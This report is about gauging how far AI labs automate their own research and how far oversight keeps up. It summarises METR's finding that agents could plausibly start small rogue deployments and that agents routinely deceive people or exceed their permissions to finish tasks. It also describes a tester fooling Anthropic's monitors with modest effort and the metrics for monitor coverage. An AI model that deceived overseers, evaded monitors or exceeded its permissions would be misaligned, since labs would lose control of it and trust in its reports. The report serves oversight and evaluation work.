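The best way to find out how much a monitor misses is to try to get past it. METR did this for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them. According to METR's later progress report, the main question was whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

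METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company had made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months. It had seen agents routinely deceive people or exceed their permissions to finish hard tasks, or to appear to finish them, but knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

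A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring software. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. METR therefore thought that the models of the time would find it very hard to do the same, because Anthropic could read their written reasoning. This test is much better evidence than a block rate, because the tester knew what the monitors should have caught.

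Apollo Research, another group that evaluates AI models, wants evaluators to make such tests a regular part of their work. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) breaks the statement "we monitor our agents" into separate claims that an evaluator can test. One claim is that monitors cover every place where the company uses agents internally. Another is that the monitors would detect a rogue deployment. A third is that the monitors themselves can be trusted, which matters because they often run on the developer's own models.

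The first two claims combine in a simple way. If bad actions are equally likely everywhere,

share of bad actions caught = coverage × detection rate.

A company that monitors all of its agents' work but detects only 30% of the bad actions in it catches fewer of them than a company that monitors 80% of the work and detects 90% of the bad actions there, which catches 72% overall. The second company still has a serious weakness if its agents can learn which work nobody monitors.

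A good test result can also go out of date quickly. METR's confidence in the monitors rested partly on its finding that the most advanced models had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, which gave monitors something to read. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI study published on 2 December, tracked the properties that make it possible to catch an agent doing something wrong. Many of these are weakening in new models, some faster than the institute had expected. A finding about oversight should therefore include a date and the names of the models it covers, and a company should repeat the test when it starts using a new model.

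### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has begun carrying out its plan to have outside evaluators work inside the company. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and broad access to internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

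Publication rights were harder to agree on. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. To assess the risk, an evaluator often needs the information a company most wants to protect. METR has worked with Anthropic under three different sets of terms in the past few months.

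| Project | What METR could see | What METR could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section of the August Risk Report | The internal version of the report and nothing else | Anthropic could veto or redact anything, but made no redactions |
| Acceleration assessment, August to October | Internal data, staff surveys and interviews | Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |
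| Embedded evaluation, announced in October | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | No veto; Anthropic can redact only narrow categories |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight, and say that feedback from Anthropic led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. METR could publish everything it wrote for the review, although it had little information to base it on. It saw much more information for the acceleration assessment but could publish much less of it.

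The embedded arrangement is an attempt to get both. METR and Anthropic agreed in advance on the categories for redaction, and METR can object publicly if it thinks Anthropic has cut too much, as long as it doesn't reveal what was cut. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR accepted strict confidentiality in return. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing. These terms are clearly better for the public than a veto. How much better depends on how Anthropic interprets the categories, because it treats details of training and computing power as trade secrets, and those details were also central to the acceleration assessment.

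Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, not all of whom get these terms. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second have more access and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. METR is in the third. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first, and Anthropic may give it more access and freedom to publish after its current review.

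According to Clubic, Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no stake in it and not to depend on it financially. But it has also chosen the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. It is hard to see how this meets Anthropic's own standard for independence. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

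Six evaluators may also be too few. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. Krell wants the number of evaluators to grow as the models become more capable.

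Random sampling lets a small team do more than Krell suggests, but only for problems that are fairly common. If six people each read 100 randomly chosen transcripts a day, they would read 3,000 in a working week. If they found nothing serious, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one transcript in 1,000 was bad. With at least 50 million transcripts a week, there could still be 50,000 bad ones. To find rare problems, they would also need automated monitors, which they would have to test first.

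All of this is voluntary. In the autumn of 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large laboratories signed an accord at the White House that commits their companies to independent outside audits. But the companies still have a lot of control over who audits them and what the auditors can examine.

### What companies don't report

Toner and colleagues give three reasons in their report on the Georgetown workshop why companies' voluntary disclosures about automated research are patchy. Companies have little incentive to spend money collecting the information, some of it is sensitive, and they may prefer to share whatever supports the story they want to tell investors.

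The workshop's participants considered several indicators especially valuable, including the size of the tasks that companies delegate to AI, measurements of how fast research is advancing, and researchers' own impressions. Another indicator that is easy to collect is the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it has released. A growing gap would mean that outsiders were testing models that no longer did the company's research.

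Companies have released more information since the workshop met in July 2025, including Anthropic's index and OpenAI's counts of human interventions. But this reporting is still not systematic, as Sarma and colleagues found. They also describe AI systems that do research inside laboratories as an existing security problem. These systems have an insider's access to code, data and models, so someone who compromised one could subtly influence the AI systems that come after it. Outsiders would therefore need to know how a company protects its agents as well as how it monitors them.

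The workshop did not settle on firm recommendations, but participants generally favoured more transparency. Companies could give detailed information to the government in confidence and a more general account to the public. The US government could ask for the detailed information through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or require it under existing powers such as the Defense Production Act. Toner and colleagues also suggest protecting whistleblowers who report dangerous but legal conduct, which most existing laws don't cover. RAND's researchers look for policies that would work well across a range of possible futures, because nobody yet knows how much AI is speeding up AI research.

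### Which laws reach inside the laboratory

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) explicitly covers AI that a company uses internally. Large developers must describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also file quarterly summaries of their assessments. The law also protects whistleblowers at these companies.

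SB 53 therefore requires companies to consider the problem, but Toner and colleagues find that it does little to make the indicators of automation public. A company can describe its monitoring at length without reporting how often it fails. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers also found no public record of who at these companies is responsible for the assessments or the quarterly summaries. The public record includes a role that can approve a model for temporary use before an audit is finished, but none that can withdraw it.

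The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Toner and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the Code's effect on these indicators, and warn that the Act may not cover AI that a company uses internally outside the EU. If so, an American company that ran its research agents only in the United States might not have to report on them to the EU until it released a model there.

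Stricter rules are under discussion. In September, California's governor ordered state agencies to draft stronger safety recommendations. OpenAI has said laboratories should be required to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement.

### The case for secrecy

Companies have other reasons for secrecy besides Anthropic's concern that its data could help other developers move faster. Figures for computing power reveal a company's resources and priorities to its rivals, and some details would help people who want to misuse the models.

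Legal requirements also have drawbacks. Some participants at the Georgetown workshop who had worked in government thought AI companies were already fairly willing to share information informally. A strict duty to disclose could give lawyers more say over what the companies share. It could also lock in indicators that soon become outdated, which is a serious risk when a test can go from informative to saturated within a year.

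Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive metrics confidentially and publish only industry-wide totals, which would show the trend without exposing any one company. Totals would also hide a single careless company, so someone with access to the individual figures would have to be able to act on them. Governments could start with informal requests and revise the list of indicators as they learn which ones are useful.

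The commercial argument for withholding information is also much weaker for oversight than for research methods. An overall detection rate would not help a competitor train a better model, although a breakdown of which attacks get past a monitor would help an attacker. Chan and colleagues rate data on defects and subversion attempts as moderately to highly sensitive, largely because the results could damage confidence in the company. A company might not want to publish them for that reason, but customers and governments would want to see them for the same reason.

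## Combining the evidence into one stage

A company could publish all of these measurements and still leave readers unsure which stage it had reached. Somebody has to decide how much each measurement counts and what to do when they indicate different stages. Software engineers have worked on this problem since 1986, when the US government asked for a way to judge the contractors who wrote its software.

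### Rules from software engineering

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University responded with the Capability Maturity Model (CMM). Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993), in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*, describe its five levels:

- At Level 1 (Initial), teams improvise, and success depends on talented individuals.
- At Level 2 (Repeatable), managers track cost, schedule and features, so a team can repeat an earlier success on a similar project.
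- At Level 3 (Defined), every project follows a version of one documented process.
- At Level 4 (Managed), the organisation measures its process and products and keeps them within set limits.
- At Level 5 (Optimizing), it uses those measurements to keep improving the process.

Levels 2 to 5 contain 18 areas of practice, each with its own goals. An organisation reaches a level only if it meets every goal at that level and below. Tracking projects properly is a Level 2 requirement, so a company that failed to do this but met the goals in the other 17 areas would be at Level 1.

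The rule is strict because each level depends on the one before. Without a standard process, measurements from different projects aren't comparable. If the measurements aren't stable, random variation hides the effect of any change to the process. Noisy scores cause the same problem in self-improvement loops. Paulk and colleagues say companies can benefit from some higher-level practices early, but warn that practices without a foundation tend to fail under pressure.

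SPICE, an international standard for assessing software processes, rates each process separately. VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE PAM 4.1 Preview* (2026), the car industry's version, has six capability levels: incomplete (0), performed (1), managed (2), established (3), predictable (4) and innovating (5). Assessors rate one attribute at level 1 and two at each higher level, marking each as not achieved (up to 15%), partially achieved (up to 50%), largely achieved (up to 85%) or fully achieved (above 85%). To reach a level, a process must at least largely achieve that level's attributes and fully achieve those of all lower levels.

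Suppose assessors give a company's software testing 95% on the Level 1 attribute, 90% and 84% on the two Level 2 attributes, and 100% on both Level 3 attributes. The 84% is enough for Level 2 but too low for Level 3, so the process is at Level 2. Two more points on that attribute would raise it to Level 3, and two careful assessors could easily differ by that much.

### One level or a profile

*Capability Maturity Model Integration* (CMMI), the CMM's successor, offers both approaches. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) explains that the staged version gives a whole organisation one level, which requires it to satisfy all the related process areas. The continuous version rates areas separately, as SPICE does.

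Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, make a good case for separate ratings. In spring 2026 they interviewed 18 senior practitioners about AI in software development, and concluded that a single scale hid more than it revealed. Two of the researchers had published a five-level model the year before. The team replaced it with eight ratings, including how much authority AI agents have, how well the surrounding system contains them and how people oversee them. At one government ministry, 94% of staff used generative AI daily while officials were still writing the policies for it, so a single level would have to describe the ministry as either advanced or immature.

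Bosch and colleagues propose that trustworthiness depends on whether the controls fit the authority that agents have, so higher ratings in this model are not necessarily better. Controls that are too light for that authority create risk, and ones that are too heavy create needless friction. This hypothesis comes from interviews, and nobody has yet tested it with data on outcomes.

A profile is harder to use than a single level, though. Bosch and colleagues think single scales have lasted largely because executives find them easier to understand. A profile of eight numbers also leaves the reader to decide which combinations are acceptable.

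### Do higher levels predict better results?

In *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measures of Software Development Process Capability*, El Emam and Birk (1999) tested whether SPICE ratings predicted how well projects went. Using two years of assessments from around the world, they compared ratings for three processes (design, coding, and integration and testing) with six measures of performance, such as keeping to budget. In organisations with more than 50 IT staff, seven of the 18 possible links were statistically significant and had a correlation of at least 0.3. Five of the seven involved design. In smaller organisations, only one link met both criteria.

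A correlation of 0.3 means the ratings account for about 9% of the variation between projects, so even a link that passed the test could be weak. The performance data also came from questionnaires. Well-run companies may get both better ratings and better results.

Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter's (2000) study of the CMM, *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, helps explain how higher levels might be beneficial. It examined 30 products from one large IT firm. More mature processes took extra effort, but the higher quality that came with them saved more time and effort than the processes added. Agrawal and Chari studied 37 Level 5 projects in four organisations and found that most of the factors previously linked to effort, quality and development time had less influence on these projects. This fits the idea that mature organisations are more predictable, although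 the study had no lower-level projects for comparison.

Success stories from individual companies are weaker evidence. El Emam and Birk point out that companies whose programmes failed rarely publish the results, and that companies with poor processes rarely keep the data. They also cite a study of 15 projects in one organisation in which the relationships were all in the expected direction but not strong.

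Critics have also questioned what the levels are based on. In *The Immaturity of CMM*, Bach (1994) asked where the model's many assertions about good practice came from. Curtis, who helped write the model, replied in *A Mature View of the CMM* that much of the criticism rested on misconceptions, and that the framework made sense of the well-run projects and the disasters Curtis had seen. Such experience is a reasonable basis for a model but doesn't test it. Paulk and colleagues acknowledged in 1993 that they had too few examples of the top two levels to generalise from, and had defined these levels partly by analogy with other industries.

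Newer models often have the same weakness. *A Value-driven Approach for Software Process Improvement* (2021) summarises literature reviews that found a lack of theory and empirical validation. Wolf, Schröder and colleagues (*Maturity²*, 2026) compared four models for grading how easily an organisation can replace its encryption methods. Three had no criteria that different assessors could verify, and the fourth had them only in part. None gave adequate guidance on how to improve. For the three models that they evaluated themselves, two researchers reached each verdict in joint discussion, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed independently.

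A scale for AI laboratories can't earn trust the way SPICE did, because there are too few leading laboratories for a study of correlations. It therefore has to rely more on conditions that people can check directly.

### A ladder for codebases

In *The AI Codebase Maturity Model*, Anderson (2026) of IBM Research applies the CMM's approach to software that AI agents maintain. Its levels depend on which feedback mechanisms exist, whereas those in most comparable models depend on how little work people do.

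| Level | What AI does | Mechanism the level needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisted | Responds to prompts, and a person reviews everything | None |
| 2. Instructed | Follows the project's conventions | Written instructions that agents read at the start of each session |
| 3. Measured | Works as before, while people track how well it does | Reliable tests, and records of which changes people accept |
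| 4. Adaptive | Adjusts its work in response to the results | Rules that act on the measurements automatically |
| 5. Semi-automated | Finds problems and proposes fixes, which people approve | Regular analysis of accepted changes, which updates the agents' guidance |
| 6. Fully autonomous | Merges and reverses changes itself, while people set policy and audit afterwards | A supervisor that coordinates several agents, and a way to undo their work |

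Anderson argues that nobody can skip a level, because each level needs the mechanisms of the levels below it. At Level 4, for instance, the system stopped working on one category of changes after people had accepted only 11 of 140. It could not have done this without the Level 3 records. Anderson also found a test that passed only 85% of the time because of a timing fault. A person might tolerate that, but a system that merges code automatically would block good changes at random.

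The evidence comes from KubeStellar Console, a dashboard for managing groups of servers, which Anderson built with AI agents. The project climbed the levels in order, so its success doesn't establish that skipping one would have failed. That would require evidence from other projects that tried to skip a level. Anderson acknowledges this kind of survivorship bias, as well as the study's reliance on a single maintainer and only a week at Level 6.

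During that week, agents merged more than 20 changes by themselves without causing an incident in production. Twenty merges without an incident are only enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 14% of such merges cause one. Anderson also credits the new multi-agent system with doubling the project's output in April 2026, from 40 merged changes a day to 81. But 81 a day is about 2,100 changes in 26 days, and the paper attributes only 20 or so to the system's autonomous merging, so most of the increase must have another explanation.

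Even so, the principle is useful for grading laboratories. A check should exist and be tested before AI gets the freedom that depends on it.

### Five stages for an AI laboratory

This report combines the scales and tests described so far into the five stages below, which no laboratory or standards body uses. The first four correspond roughly to Epoch AI's ratings AL2 to AL5, and the fifth requires self-amplification.

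| Stage | Capability required | Evidence that would show it | Governance evidence to accompany it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI assists | AI speeds up parts of most research tasks, while people drive and review the work | A trial comparing similar work with and without AI | A complete list of where staff use AI and who is responsible for its output | The work takes as long, or longer, with AI |
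| 2. AI collaborates | AI does large parts of most tasks under close direction | Ratings of a fixed task list, with people checking a random sample | The rate at which defects in AI's work get past review | People discard or redo most of what AI produces |
| 3. AI leads under supervision | AI completes most tasks from a high-level request, including deciding what to try next | Few interventions on long tasks of fixed difficulty, and blind comparisons of AI's plans with researchers' plans | Tests with planted flaws, for both monitors and human reviewers | People have to rescue most long tasks, or AI's plans usually lose |
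| 4. AI runs the cycle | AI chooses a problem and carries the work through to a better successor, while people set goals and approve releases | A full cycle under outside observation, with a log of every human action and an audit of the successor | Attempts by outsiders to evade the monitors, and a drill in which people stop the cycle and undo its changes | The cycle stalls without help, or the successor does no better in the audit |
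| 5. AI improves the cycle | Each round of improvement leads to a larger one | Swap tests over at least three generations, with equal budgets and growing gains | Stage 4's tests, repeated for each generation before it takes over | Later generations bring no larger gains than earlier ones |

Under the SPICE rule for combining these conditions, a laboratory reaches a stage if it largely or fully meets that stage's conditions and fully meets those of every lower stage. For capability at the first four stages, the percentages can be shares of research work, weighted by the hours each task would take a person without AI. Assessors would need to use judgement for conditions that have no natural percentage.

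Stage 5 needs its own test because a laboratory could stay at Stage 4 indefinitely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that greater AI participation does not demonstrate sustained self-improvement, and that a change to one component may not improve a system's general research ability. An AI could therefore run every cycle by itself even if each cycle brought a smaller gain than the last.

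The reverse could also happen, and this is a more serious problem for a ladder. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the share of potential gains that reaches the next system can be high even when people remain heavily involved. If staff quickly checked and adopted AI's best ideas, research could become self-amplifying while the laboratory was still at Stage 2 or 3, and the SPICE rule would hide this. Assessors should therefore report any evidence of self-amplification straight away, whatever the laboratory's stage.

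Nobody has yet observed a laboratory at Stage 4 or 5, so these definitions are as provisional as the CMM's top levels were in 1993.

### One laboratory, two grades

Anthropic has published the most evidence, so it is the best laboratory to use as a test case. The next table lists five findings about Anthropic from 2026 and the stage each might suggest by itself.

| Finding | Stage suggested |
|---|---|
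| Claude writes more than 90% of the company's code | 3 |
| Claude agents designed and ran every experiment on a safety question that people had set | 3 |
| More than 90% of research and development work is at AL3 or higher, with 26% at AL4 and none at AL5 | 2 |
| When a researcher had chosen the next step well, models' proposals won only about 20% of the time | 1 |
| METR estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI | 4 |

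Speed gets a 4 because Anthropic's safety policy puts such a doubling at the same threshold as AI that could replace the whole research staff. The five scores average 2.6, which rounds to Stage 3.

Requiring every condition gives a much lower grade. Anthropic meets the capability conditions for Stages 1 and 2, since more than 90% of its work is at AL3 or higher and the rule requires more than 85%. It misses Stage 3 because Claude leads only 26% of the work, and even a "largely achieved" rating requires more than 50%. On capability alone, Anthropic is therefore at Stage 2.

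The governance conditions lower the grade further. Stage 1 requires a complete list of where staff use AI. A fair rating for that condition is "largely achieved", because Anthropic has disclosed that some of its agents went unmonitored. Stage 2 requires a rate for defects that get past review, but Anthropic has published only a related figure, for the bugs behind certain past incidents. On public evidence, Stage 1 is the only stage for which Anthropic meets every condition.

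The average is higher mainly because strong results make up for weak ones. It also gives engineering a lot of weight, since the first two findings depend heavily on it, and it includes no governance evidence. Leaving out METR's estimate would reduce the average to 2.25 and the grade to Stage 2.

The strict grade has a different weakness, in that it counts missing evidence as failure. If Anthropic published a complete list of its agents and a low defect rate, it could move from Stage 1 to Stage 2 without changing how it works. Assessors should therefore mark each condition as met, failed or not shown. Evaluators inside the company could settle some of the conditions that outsiders must mark as not shown.

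The strict method is still better for deciding whether a laboratory has reached a stage, because anyone can see which condition the laboratory missed and argue about that condition. An average of 2.6 doesn't show what needs fixing. But the strict method also involves judgement, so two teams should grade the laboratory separately and publish their disagreements.

### Should weak governance lower the grade?

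There is a good argument for a combined grade when companies want to score highly. The CMM began as a way to judge contractors, who had a reason to improve if a higher level helped them win work. Similarly, an AI company that wanted to advertise Stage 3 would have to test its monitors and publish the results. A combined grade also fits the ordinary meaning of "maturity". Anderson describes a team that gives AI full autonomy without measuring its work as reckless rather than mature.

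However, a combined grade could make a dangerous company look harmless. If AI ran a company's whole research cycle with no effective oversight, the company would fail even Stage 1. A company that barely used AI would also fail Stage 1, so the grade would hide a difference that governments would want to know about.

Companies also have an incentive to seek a lower grade when a high stage brings duties. If weak oversight lowered the grade that triggered a duty, such as the halt at OpenAI's Critical level, a company could avoid the duty by neglecting its monitors or keeping the test results private. This is reason enough not to use a combined grade in a safety policy or a law.

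Separate grades avoid both problems. On public evidence, Anthropic would be at Stage 2 for capability and Stage 1 for governance. The difference between the two grades roughly indicates whether controls are keeping up with AI's authority. A regulator could base a company's duties on the capability grade alone, and require the company's governance to reach the next stage before AI took over more of the work.
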